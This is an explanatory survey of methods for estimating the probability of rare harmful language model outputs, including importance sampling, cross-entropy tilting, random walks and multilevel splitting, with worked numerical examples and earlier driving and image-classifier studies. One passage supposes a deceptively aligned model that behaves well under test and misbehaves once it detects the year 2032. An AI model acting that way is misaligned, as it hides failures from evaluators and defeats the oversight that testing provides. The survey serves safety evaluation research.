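# Estimating the probability of rare language model outputs: importance sampling and rare-event simulation

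## What is being estimated, and why ordinary sampling fails

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs on different runs. Rare-event estimation for language models means estimating the probability of very rare outputs, such as working instructions for a poison from a model trained to refuse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance will probably not appear in the test but will almost certainly occur in use. Statistics, reliability engineering and physical simulation have older methods for such problems, but researchers have only recently applied them to language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling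 for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as still at an early stage.

### The parts of a language model that matter here

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models used in Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called an activation. A single matrix multiplication turns the last activation into the logits, so that activation alone determines which token has the highest logit.

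There are two common ways to choose the next token from the logits. Greedy (argmax) decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so the output is a fixed function of the prompt. Sampling draws a token at random, giving token i a probability proportional to exp(logit of i / temperature). Whoever runs the model can choose the temperature, which can greatly affect the probability of rare outputs, so an event's probability depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. For example, suppose only three tokens exist, with logits 5, 3 and 0. The third has a probability of about 1 in 170 at temperature 1 and about 1 in 22,000 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

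The model generates a longer output by repeating this step, adding each new token to the text that the next one depends on. The probability of a complete output is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute that product exactly for any one output, but an event like "the output contains usable instructions" covers an enormous number of outputs. With a vocabulary of 48,262, there are nearly 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful ones.

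A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes slightly. Tokens are discrete and can't change slightly, but one can write a token as a long vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, then take the gradient of a logit with respect to that vector. This gives a rough linear estimate, for every token in the vocabulary at once, of how much the logit would rise or fall if that token replaced the current one. Several methods use these estimates to find prompts that make the event more likely.

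### The problem in general form

Wu and Hilton give the problem the name "low probability estimation" and define it with three ingredients: a model M that maps an input x to an output M(x), an input distribution p from which x comes, and a property C that is 1 if the output has it and 0 if not. The number wanted is the event probability

μ = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from p.

In their own experiments, the property is simply that the model's next token, chosen by argmax, is a particular token t. This means that the logit of t exceeds every other logit.

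A single token is little cause for concern, since a filter could block it, but the definition also covers broader behaviors. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work Wu and Hilton did there, gives the example of a model writing buggy code. This event can be made precise enough to have a probability by defining it as GPT-4 ending its reply with "yes" when shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs. μ is then the probability that GPT-4 judges the code to be buggy.

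Because the judge defines the event, its mistakes become part of μ, and they distort it more when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in ten thousand, the judge will flag about one output in ten thousand overall. Nearly all of those flags are false alarms, yet a perfect estimator of μ would return that figure.

### Two sources of chance

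In Wu and Hilton's set-up, all the randomness is in the prompt. They draw a string of tokens from a distribution such as "English words" or "hexadecimal characters", and that string determines the model's answer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead holds one prompt fixed and estimates how often the model, sampling at random, gives a harmful output. The experiments used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge marked the greedy output harmful on 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 outputs sampled per request at temperature 1, 74.0% of requests had at least one harmful output. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

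These percentages count requests with at least one hit, so they are not failure rates. A request whose harmful outputs have a probability of one in ten thousand will show one in 10,000 draws 63% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to the judge's false alarms, and one might wonder whether the rise is mostly that. Probably not for Llama. If every flag on Olmo's outputs were false, the judge's false-alarm rate would come to about 2 in 100,000, and the same rate on Llama's outputs would account for roughly 18% of requests and not 74%. (This supposes that the judge errs equally often on both models, which nobody has shown.)

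A model in use faces both kinds of chance at once, since people send varied prompts and the model samples its answers. Write μ(x) for the probability of the event given the fixed prompt x; this is what Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability and Angell and colleagues the query-risk. The rate in use is its average over prompts:

μ = E[μ(x)], with x drawn from p.

With argmax choice μ(x) can only be 0 or 1, and the average is then just the share of prompts that trigger the event, which is Wu and Hilton's case. For n particular prompts with one random output each, Jones and colleagues give the chance of at least one event as

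1 − (1 − μ(x₁)) × (1 − μ(x₂)) × … × (1 − μ(xₙ)).

If the prompts are themselves independent draws from p, averaging over the draws gives 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, and only the average matters.

Two models with the same average failure probability μ can carry different risks when prompts are repeated or the mix of prompts changes. Suppose μ is one in a million for both. In the first model, every prompt has that chance of causing a failure. In the second, one prompt in 10,000 has a 1% chance and the rest have none. Over a million fresh prompts, the two models are equally likely to fail. But if someone sends one of the second model's bad prompts a hundred times, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, compared with one in ten thousand for the first model. And if the bad prompts become a hundred times more common, the second model's failure rate rises a hundredfold while the first model's stays the same.

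Real models seem closer to the second kind. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without adversarial intent can change its μ(x) by several orders of magnitude. So even an accurate estimate for a single prompt is a poor guide to the rate in deployment.

### The error of counting

The obvious way to estimate μ is naive sampling: run the model n times under the original distribution, count the events, and divide by n. Each run contributes a 1 with probability μ and a 0 otherwise, and a variable like that has variance μ(1 − μ). The average of n independent runs has variance μ(1 − μ)/n. What counts for a small probability is the error relative to μ itself (being off by 0.001 is harmless if μ is one half and hopeless if μ is one in a million), so take the square root and divide by μ:

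relative error = √((1 − μ)/(nμ)).

For small μ, the relative error is very nearly 1/√(nμ), where nμ is the expected number of events in n runs. The precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many events one sees. A relative error of 10% needs about 100 events, and hence about 100/μ runs.

Rules of thumb in the literature follow from the same formula but differ in precision. Liu and colleagues estimate that an event with probability near 10^-5 needs around 10^6 samples, which means ten expected events and an error of about 32%. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives roughly 10^18 samples for an event of probability 10^-18, which means one expected event and an error as large as the probability itself.

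If nμ is well below 1, the usual result is no events and an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton object that the estimate is then zero whether the probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20. Still, n clean runs (runs with no events) do give an upper bound on μ. Their probability is (1 − μ)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−nμ) and equals 0.05 when nμ = ln 20, or about 3.0. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n at 95% confidence, because if μ were any larger, the chance of n clean runs would be less than 5%. For example, ten thousand clean runs rule out probabilities above about 3 in 10,000 at that confidence level, but they give no lower bound.

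| Event probability μ | Runs for one expected event | Runs for 10% relative error | Clean runs for a 95% upper bound of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

Small probabilities can still be estimated. Ordinary sampling needs so many samples because it relies on the event occurring by itself under the original distribution, and other methods avoid this. The best known is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that favours the event and then reweights the samples. Another approach uses knowledge of the model's structure. *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which the event requires three conditions to hold together, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are known to be independent, one can estimate each probability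 separately and multiply them, which Alignment Research Center says takes about 3 million samples instead of 10^18. That is optimistic, since with a million samples for each condition, at least one of the three will have no hits about three times in four. Even so, estimating the product to within 10% relative error would take around a billion samples in total, against 10^20 for counting. This method depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million and the product would be too small by a factor of 10^12.

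### Why an event nobody has seen can matter

The simplest reason to estimate such small probabilities is that models receive many prompts. Suppose μ is one in a million and people send a million independent prompts. The expected number of events is 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, which is 63%. Angell and colleagues, in a footnote using the same numbers, treat these two quantities as approximately equal, but that holds only when nμ, the expected number of events, is well below 1. Here there is a 37% chance of no event, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. A test of 10,000 runs on the same model would have had a 1% chance of producing at least one event.

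A million prompts is also very few by today's standards. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026). If each user sent one prompt a week, a one-in-a-million event would happen about 1,200 times a week.

The other reason is that the prompts change. Everything above holds for one stated input distribution, and an event that is rare under the test distribution may be common among the prompts the model later receives. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that users may deliberately search for failures with more resources than the developer's testers had, or may accidentally enter kinds of input that the testers never considered. Jones and colleagues assume for their forecasts that test prompts and real prompts come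 from the same distribution. They say that prompts from a trial release can bring the two closer but can't track changes over time.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well only while it seems to be under test, known as deceptive alignment. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If no prompt in the test distribution contains any sign of that year, μ for this failure is zero under that distribution, and even a perfect estimator would return zero.

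Wu and Hilton suggest making the distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, however small, and then estimating μ under that distribution. This would require a definition of the target event strict enough that a harmless model could not trigger it by accident. Someone would also have to specify the distribution. The Alignment Research Center concedes that uniformly random text would contain the dangerous inputs only in a trivial sense, mixed with wildly unrealistic ones, and that a more realistic distribution can miss them altogether, because a deceptive system might misbehave only on one particular input that the testers don't know about or can't produce.

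## Importance sampling, random walks and splitting

The main alternatives to naive sampling all predate language models. Below, x is the random quantity, either a prompt or an output, and C(x) is 1 if the event occurs for x and 0 otherwise.

### The importance sampling identity

By definition, μ is the sum of C(x)p(x) over all x. Take any other distribution q, the proposal, and multiply and divide each term by q(x):

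μ = Σ C(x) p(x) = Σ C(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) = E[C(x) w(x)], with x drawn from q and w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The last expression is an average under q. So one can draw x₁, …, xₙ from q instead of p and compute

μ-hat = (1/n) × [C(x₁)w(x₁) + … + C(xₙ)w(xₙ)].

Each term has mean μ, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true probability. If q = p, every weight is 1 and the estimator reduces to naive sampling.

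Dividing by q(x) is valid only if q(x) is above zero wherever the event can happen. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) gives this support condition as the requirement that q(x) may be zero only where C(x)p(x) is zero. If a proposal never produces French text, for instance, μ-hat converges to the probability that the event happens in a language other than French, and drawing more samples doesn't fix this.

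The best proposal is the conditional distribution q(x) = p(x | event), which equals p(x)/μ inside the event and zero outside. Every draw from it hits the event and has the weight p(x)/q(x) = μ, so the variance is zero and a single draw gives the exact answer. But computing that weight requires already knowing μ. The ideal proposal is still useful as a target, because a good proposal must hit the event often and spread its hits over the event in roughly the same proportions as p.

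### Where the variance comes from

The variance formula separates these two requirements. Let r be the event's probability under the proposal. Write p_E(x) = p(x)/μ and q_E(x) = q(x)/r for the two distributions restricted to the event. For any x in the event, the weight is then (μ/r) × p_E(x)/q_E(x). Square it and average over draws from q, of which a share r hit:

E[C(x) w(x)²] = r × (μ/r)² × E[(p_E/q_E)²] = (μ²/r)(1 + χ²).

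The inner average is over draws from q_E, and χ² is that average minus 1. It is zero if the two restricted distributions agree and grows as they come apart. Subtracting μ² gives the variance of one term, and dividing by μ² makes it relative:

relative variance per draw = (1 + χ²)/r − 1 = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

The first term comes from draws that miss the event, and the second from unequal weights among the hits. Dividing their sum by n and taking the square root gives the relative error for n independent draws. Naive sampling has r = μ and χ² = 0, so the formula reduces to the one for counting.

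For example, a standard normal variable is known to exceed 5 with probability 2.87 × 10^-7. If the proposal is a normal with the same spread but centred at 5, the weight is exp(−5x + 12.5). Half the draws exceed 5, so the first term of the relative variance is 1. The second is 4.68, which makes the relative variance 5.68 per draw. Ten thousand draws therefore give a relative error of 2.4%. Naive sampling would need about 6 billion draws to match that.

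| Proposal | r | χ² | Relative variance per draw | Draws for 2.4% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal (naive sampling) | 2.87 × 10^-7 | 0 | 3.5 million | 6.1 billion |
| Normal centred at 5, standard deviation 1 | 0.5 | 2.34 | 5.68 | 10,000 |
| Normal centred at 5, standard deviation 0.6 | 0.5 | infinite | infinite | no fixed number |
| 5 plus an exponential variable with mean 0.2 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 9 |

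Most of the second proposal's variance arises because its distribution above 5 differs from the standard normal's. Standard normal values that exceed 5 do so by 0.19 on average, while the proposal's exceed it by 0.80. The last proposal in the table, an exercise in Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018), starts exactly at 5 and falls off at nearly the same rate as the normal density. Nine draws from it give about as accurate an estimate as 10,000 from the second proposal.

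The third proposal hits the event exactly as often as the second, but its variance is infinite. Its tail falls off much faster than that of the original distribution, so it draws values far beyond 5 too rarely, and the few it does draw have enormous weights. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this kind of fault under-coverage, meaning that the proposal gives too little probability to ways of reaching the event that matter under p. A high hit rate doesn't prevent under-coverage, which is also hard to detect from the weights because the draws that would reveal it are rare.

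### Tilting the original distribution

A standard way to build a proposal is to multiply p by a factor that grows with some score s(x) and rescale:

q(x) = p(x) exp(θ s(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = E[exp(θ s(x))] under p.

This is exponential tilting, and θ sets its strength. The weight is Z(θ) exp(−θ s(x)). Tilting a standard normal with s(x) = x gives a normal centred at θ, so the proposal centred at 5 was a tilt by 5. The lecture notes *Further Variance Reduction Methods* use the same method to estimate the probability that a standard normal exceeds 25. With ten million draws, the 95% confidence interval is 3.053 × 10^-138 to 3.074 × 10^-138. With a good proposal, the relative variance per draw grows much more slowly than the event's rarity. It rises from 5.68 for a threshold of 5 to about 30 for a threshold of 25, although exceeding 25 is some 10^131 times rarer.

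Computing the weight requires Z(θ), which is exp(θ²/2) in the normal case. For a language model's outputs, Z(θ) is in general a sum over every possible output. Self-normalized importance sampling avoids computing Z(θ) by dividing the weighted sum of hits by the sum of all the weights, which cancels the unknown constant. The proposal must then cover everything that p covers, including the parts outside the event. Owen notes that even the best proposal for this method puts only half its draws in the event. For a rare event, his lower bound on the relative variance is about 4 divided by the number of draws.

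Tilting gets harder as the number of random quantities grows. Owen estimates the probability that a software project takes more than 70 days, when it takes about 18 on average. The project has ten tasks with random, exponentially distributed durations. His first proposal distribution made every task four times as long on average. One of the 10,000 draws carried 43% of the total weight, and the sample was equivalent to about five equally weighted draws. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain whose delays hold up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, this gave an estimated probability of 3.2 × 10^-5 with an error of about 1%, and a variance about 1,200 times lower than that of naive sampling.

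The variance formula explains the difference. Lengthening a task that has no bearing on the event adds noise to the weights without improving r. For an exponential duration made four times as long, the average squared weight is 16/7, or about 2.3, and these factors multiply across independent tasks. If the six tasks off the critical path had no influence on the event, lengthening them all this much would multiply 1 + χ² by about 143.

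A language model's output has one such random choice per token. Yang and colleagues point out that the weight of a whole output is the product of the ratios at its tokens, so small discrepancies compound. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of nearly 14,000. They also note that the classical constructions use a family of proposals with few parameters, whereas a language model has a different next-token distribution for each possible preceding text.

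### The cross-entropy method

Owen chose which tasks to lengthen by thinking about the project. The cross-entropy method automates this choice. It searches a family of proposals with adjustable parameters for the member closest to the ideal p(x | event), measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the two distributions under the ideal one. For many common families, this means setting the proposal's mean to the mean of x given the event. In the normal example, that puts the centre at 5.19, and the estimate has practically the same variance as with a centre of 5.

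That mean is also unknown at the start, and if the event is rare there are no hits from which to estimate it. De Boer and colleagues therefore approach the event in stages, for events of the form "the score s(x) is at least γ":

1. Draw a sample, at first from p itself, and compute the scores.
2. Set a temporary threshold that only the top share of the sample reaches (typically 1% to 10%), or use γ if that is lower.
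3. Average the draws at or above the threshold, each multiplied by its importance weight, and make the result the new mean of the proposal.
4. Repeat with the new proposal until the temporary threshold reaches γ.
5. Draw a larger, fresh sample from the final proposal and compute μ-hat.

De Boer and colleagues tried this on a network of five links with random lengths, estimating the probability that the shortest path across it exceeds 2. Five rounds of 1,000 draws and a final sample of 100,000 gave 1.34 × 10^-5 with an estimated error of 3%, in about 3 seconds. Naive sampling needed 100 million draws and well over an hour and a half to reach the same precision, and gave 1.30 × 10^-5. The method identified which links to lengthen without being given the critical path. It raised the mean length of the first link from 0.25 to 1.69 and left the third almost unchanged, at 0.129 instead of 0.1.

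It can also cover one part of the event and miss the rest. Owen applied it to two independent standard normal variables. When the event was that both exceed 6, the proposal moved to that region and the estimate was good. But when the event was that at least one exceeds 6, the proposal moved along only one axis, and the estimate was about half the true value. This is under-coverage again, and it is hard to notice because draws from a proposal centred on one axis exceed 6 on the other only about once in a billion times. Nothing in the sample looks wrong, and the estimated error is small.

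A sampler can mix several proposals, one for each known way the event can happen. It can also draw a fixed share α of the sample from p itself, which keeps every weight at or below 1/α. This rules out infinite variance, but the guarantee is weak for a rare event. With α at one tenth, the estimate could at worst still need about ten times as many samples as naive sampling for the same precision. Neither precaution helps much if the event can happen in a way nobody has thought of.

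### Metropolis–Hastings

Sometimes one can write down the distribution one would like to sample from but has no direct way of drawing from it. The ideal proposal is like this: p(x | event) is proportional to p(x) inside the event and zero outside, yet drawing from p and keeping the hits is just naive sampling. Metropolis–Hastings gets there by a random walk. Let π be the wanted distribution, known up to a constant, and let k(x′ | x) be the probability of proposing a move to x′ from x. At each step:

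1. Propose a new point x′ from k(x′ | x).
2. Accept it with probability min{1, [π(x′) k(x | x′)] / [π(x) k(x′ | x)]}.
3. If the proposal fails, stay at x and count x again.

The rule makes moves from x to x′ exactly as frequent under π as moves back, so once the walk's distribution is π, it stays π. If the walk can also get from any point to any other and doesn't cycle, its distribution converges to π from any starting point.

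In the normal example, suppose the walk is at 5.2 and proposes moves symmetrically, so k cancels. It always accepts a move to 5.1, where the density is higher. It accepts a move to 5.4 with probability exp(−1.06), or 35%. It always rejects a move to 4.9, which is outside the event.

The rule uses only ratios of π, so any constant factor cancels. The walk can therefore sample from p(x | event) without knowing μ, but it can't estimate μ on its own, because μ is the constant that cancels. Even a million different harmful outputs collected this way would show only what the failures look like, not how often they occur.

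Successive points in the walk are also similar, so a thousand steps give less information than a thousand independent draws. Small moves explore slowly, while large moves are mostly rejected because they land on improbable points. If x is a vector of continuous numbers, a gradient can help by steering proposals toward higher probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses such a walk, with an acceptance rule that corrects for this bias in the proposals.

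However, a gradient doesn't help a walk cross a gap. If the event consists of groups of outputs that are far apart, a walk that starts in one group may not reach another in a practical number of steps. Yang and colleagues compared their own method with a random walk over whole outputs that Dorman and colleagues had proposed. The walk found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about 10^-5. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the walk's local changes, which make isolated groups of outputs hard to find.

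### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches the rare event through a series of more likely ones. Kahn and Harris described the idea for particles passing through matter in the proceedings of a 1949 symposium, *Monte Carlo method*, edited by Householder, Forsythe and Germond (1951). Whenever a simulated particle enters a more important region, they split it into two independent copies, each with half the weight. This shifts computing effort toward the particles that reach more important regions.

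In general form, one chooses nested events A₁, A₂, …, A_m, each containing the next, with the target event as the last. Then

μ = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A_m | A_{m−1}).

Six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million, and each factor is easy to estimate. A progress score that rises toward the target event usually defines the nested events, with each event requiring a higher score than the last.

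Copying works directly if x unfolds in time, as a queue does, or a text that a model writes token by token. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, ask only that one can pause the simulation at an intermediate state and resume it with fresh randomness. Many problems have no such time course. In *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), Au and Beck dealt with these in reliability engineering by giving the copies a random walk. With M particles the procedure runs as follows:

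1. Draw M particles from p and compute their scores.
2. Record the share that reaches the next level, and discard the others.
3. Copy survivors at random until there are M particles again.
4. Move each copy by some Metropolis–Hastings steps whose target is p restricted to scores above the current level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is the target event, then multiply the recorded shares.

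If no particle reaches the next level, the estimate is zero. To avoid this, adaptive versions choose each level from the current scores, for example the score that the top tenth of particles have reached.

In the older form of the method, the population can grow or shrink, and it was unclear how many copies to make after each success. Making too many causes the number of particles to explode, while making too few causes them to die out. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues proved in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that if each level has success probability p₀, about 1/p₀ copies is best, so that on average one of them reaches the next level. Keeping the population at M has much the same effect.

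López and Azarbahram approximate the relative variance of the estimate by summing (1 − p_k)/(p_k M) over the levels, where p_k is the success probability at level k and M is the number of particles per level. For the normal variable exceeding 5, levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 each have conditional probability 0.1, and the last step, from 4.75 to 5, has probability 0.287. With 1,000 particles per level, the first six levels contribute 0.009 each and the last contributes 0.0025. The total is 0.0565, and its square root gives a relative error of about 24% from 7,000 particles. Naive sampling would need about 62 million draws for the same error.

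The normal proposal centred at 5 would reach an error of about 3% with 7,000 draws. Splitting is clearly worse when a good proposal is already known, but it can be used without one. It requires a progress score and a way to move the particles, but no importance weights.

The choice of 0.1 isn't critical. A lower conditional probability means fewer levels but a larger error at each. For a fixed total number of particles, the formula gives almost the same error for any value between 0.1 and 0.3, but nearly three times the variance at 0.01. *Simulation based reliability method*, part of the documentation for the reliability package FFPACK, also recommends values between 0.1 and 0.3.

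### When the particles are alike or the score misleads

The figure of 24% assumes that the particles at each level are independent, but they aren't, because after the first level about 100 survivors are copied to make 1,000 particles. Each survivor has about ten copies, and only the random walk separates them. If the walk moves the particles slowly, so that the 1,000 at each later level are only as informative as 250 independent ones, those levels contribute four times as much variance and the error rises to about 45%. If the copies don't move at all, the method can never get beyond the largest of the original 1,000 draws, which is typically a little above 3, and the estimate for exceeding 5 is zero. *Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the OpenTURNS statistics library, warns that the traditional Metropolis–Hastings walk becomes inefficient when x has many dimensions, and recommends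 a modified walk that Au and Beck introduced for this purpose.

Longer walks can remove the correlation, but they take more computation and don't fix a bad progress score. Suppose we add a second branch to the target event, so that it happens if the normal variable x is above 5 or below −4.5. The true probability is now 3.7 × 10^-6, nearly all of it from the new branch. Let the score be x as before, except that anything below −4.5 gets the top score. This score defines the event correctly, but it ranks a particle at −4 below one at 0, so the first level removes the particle at −4. Nearly every run will then give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10^-7, which is too low by a factor of 13, and repeated runs will agree with each other.

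About one run in 300 has a particle below −4.5 in its first sample. That particle survives every level, and its copies soon fill the population. The run's estimate is then roughly one in a thousand, which is far too high. Averaged over all runs, the estimates are about right. This is compatible with Parulekar and Liu's remark that multilevel splitting is unbiased in its idealized form, since an unbiased estimator can still give the wrong answer in almost every run.

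OpenTURNS also cites published counterexamples from reliability engineering in which the shape of the failure region keeps subset simulation from converging to the true probability, so the problem isn't limited to made-up scores. It advises analysts to use whatever they know about the physics of the system. For language models there is often no natural score, because an output either contains the dangerous tool call or it doesn't. Yang and colleagues describe the ideal score for a partly written output as the probability that the event will still happen. Computing this score means summing over all possible continuations, and before the model has written a token, the score equals μ, the probability being estimated.

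## Earlier use on driving systems and image classifiers

Before applying these methods to language models, researchers used them on neural networks that drive vehicles or label images. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, put the accident rate of human drivers at about 1.5 per 100 million miles. A car as safe as a human driver would therefore have a 98.5% chance of driving a million test miles without an accident. Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but naive sampling in a simulator still requires many of them to observe a crash.

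### Importance sampling in driving simulators

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a self-driving car among five other vehicles on a simulated 2 km stretch of a Californian highway. Each run randomly drew the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds, along with 404 weights in the neural network that controlled the other drivers. This network was trained to imitate drivers recorded on the same road. The score was the shortest time to collision during the run, and the target event was a score below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds.

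The cross-entropy method chose the proposal, but it could shift the mean of each driver weight by at most 0.01. This limit was meant partly to keep the drivers realistic and partly to avoid the numerical instability of importance weights with about 500 random quantities. Under the proposal, the other vehicles tended to box in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. For a version of the car that steers mainly by laser range-finding, the proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling and cut the variance by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold.

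O'Kelly and colleagues checked these estimates against 1.3 million naive runs. At the 0.14 threshold, the naive runs gave 12.4 ± 3.1 events per million, and 100,000 draws from the proposal gave 19.8 ± 8.9. The two agree, but the naive estimate is based on only about 16 events. At the three higher thresholds, the proposal's estimates were 12% to 19% below the naive ones, in one case by about 2.5 standard errors. This gap could be due to chance or to slight under-coverage by the proposal.

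The comparison also leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to find the proposal. If all 600,000 runs had gone into naive sampling, the standard error at the 0.14 threshold would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the proposal's estimate. For a second version of the car, which steers by camera, the search took only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. But this version had no large reference run, and the proposal's estimates were below those of an equally large naive sample at all four thresholds, once by more than half. O'Kelly and colleagues call their estimates better calibrated, but smaller error bars alone can't establish that.

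As in Owen's project example, most of the random choices in a long drive add noise to the weights without affecting the event. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues addressed this with dense reinforcement learning (*Nature*, 2023), which trains virtual traffic to create dangerous situations for the tested car. The training uses only safety-critical data (Michigan Engineering, 2023). According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, this means removing the long spans in which other drivers behave as expected and keeping moments such as someone running a red light. If the virtual drivers behave normally outside those moments, p/q is 1 there, and only a few choices affect the weight. The team reports a gain of 1,000 to 100,000 times over testing in normal traffic. That is far more than O'Kelly and colleagues achieved, but part of the difference may come from how rare the events were,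 since the advantage over naive sampling grows with rarity.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The cross-entropy method needs a score that distinguishes a near miss from a safe run. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had only a record of whether each run failed. One of their agents drove on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell. After fewer than 300,000 training runs, the typical body-control agent failed about once in 110,000 runs, which is too few failures to learn a proposal from.

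They therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the agents were worse. A neural network learned to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. With f(x) as its prediction for the finished agent, the estimate goes as follows:

1. Draw a starting condition x from p and compute f(x), which costs almost nothing compared with running the agent.
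2. Accept x with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted x and record whether it fails.
4. Average 1/√f(x) over all the runs, counting zero for each run without a failure.
5. Multiply by the average of √f over a much larger sample from p.

This is importance sampling with q(x) proportional to p(x)√f(x). The square root is needed because the same starting condition can lead to different results. If μ(x) is the true probability of failure from x, the variance depends on the sum of p(x)²μ(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√μ(x). So a condition 100 times as likely to cause a failure should be oversampled only 10 times as much. If μ(x) is always 0 or 1, the square root changes nothing and the best proposal is p(x | event), as before. The same rule would apply to prompts for a language model that samples its answers.

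This method needed 750 runs to estimate the driving agent's failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of repetitions, while naive sampling needed 11,000. For the simulated body, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. The true rates were themselves estimated from naive runs, 5 million for the driving agent and 20 million for the simulated body, with two standard errors equal to 5% and 20% of the respective rates. The reduction was much larger for finding a single failure, which for the typical agent took 198 times fewer runs in driving and 3,100 times fewer with the simulated body.

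The method assumes that the weaker agents fail in the same ways as the finished one. If the finished agent has a new kind of failure, f may be close to zero where that failure occurs, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with limited samples the estimate will often be too low. They suggest running naive sampling alongside, which keeps the total computation to at most twice that of naive sampling alone, but a naive sample of practical size would probably miss the new failure too.

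### Splitting on classifiers and controllers

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used multilevel splitting to estimate how often an image classifier's answer changes when every pixel of a given image shifts by a random amount, up to a limit. The logits provide a natural score, which is the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the class the network gave the original image. The score is zero or above when the answer changes.

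Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They used 500 properties that formal verification (mathematical proof about every allowed input) could settle. Of these, 172 have inputs that violate them and 328 don't. Splitting with 10,000 particles per level found violations of all 172, while naive sampling with 10 billion samples missed 8 of them. A typical run took 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with naive sampling. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328. Splitting would run forever on an impossible event, so they stop it once the running product falls below a chosen minimum. A zero estimate from splitting therefore means only that the result would have been below this minimum.

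On images, splitting estimates matched naive runs of up to 5 billion samples wherever the event was common enough for naive sampling. Small colour photographs, with 3,072 pixel values, needed longer random walks than handwritten digits, with 784. Splitting also agreed with naive sampling on a network with about 2 million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate instead of an hour. The rarest events had no reference probability, so the only evidence for their estimates was that repeated runs agreed and that the estimates settled as the walks got longer. Repeated runs can also agree when they all miss the same part of the event. In one experiment the minimum was exp(−250), or about 10^-109, which is far too small to check by naive sampling.

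Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels of splitting with gradual ones. Let d(x) be how far the score of x falls short of the target event, with d(x) = 0 inside the event. Level k then has the unnormalized distribution

ρ_k(x) = p(x) exp(−β_k d(x)),

where β_0 = 0 gives p and larger values concentrate the samples in or near the event. Because d(x) changes smoothly in most places, the random walk can follow its gradient. If Z_k is the sum of ρ_k over all x (an integral for continuous inputs), each step is estimated from the samples on both sides of it:

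Z_k / Z_{k−1} ≈ [average of √(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1}) at level k−1] / [average of √(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k) at level k].

μ-hat is the product of these ratios and the share of final samples that lie in the event. The "neural" part is a network that learns a change of coordinates for each level, so that all the distributions look roughly like standard normals. This makes neighbouring levels overlap more and helps the random walk move.

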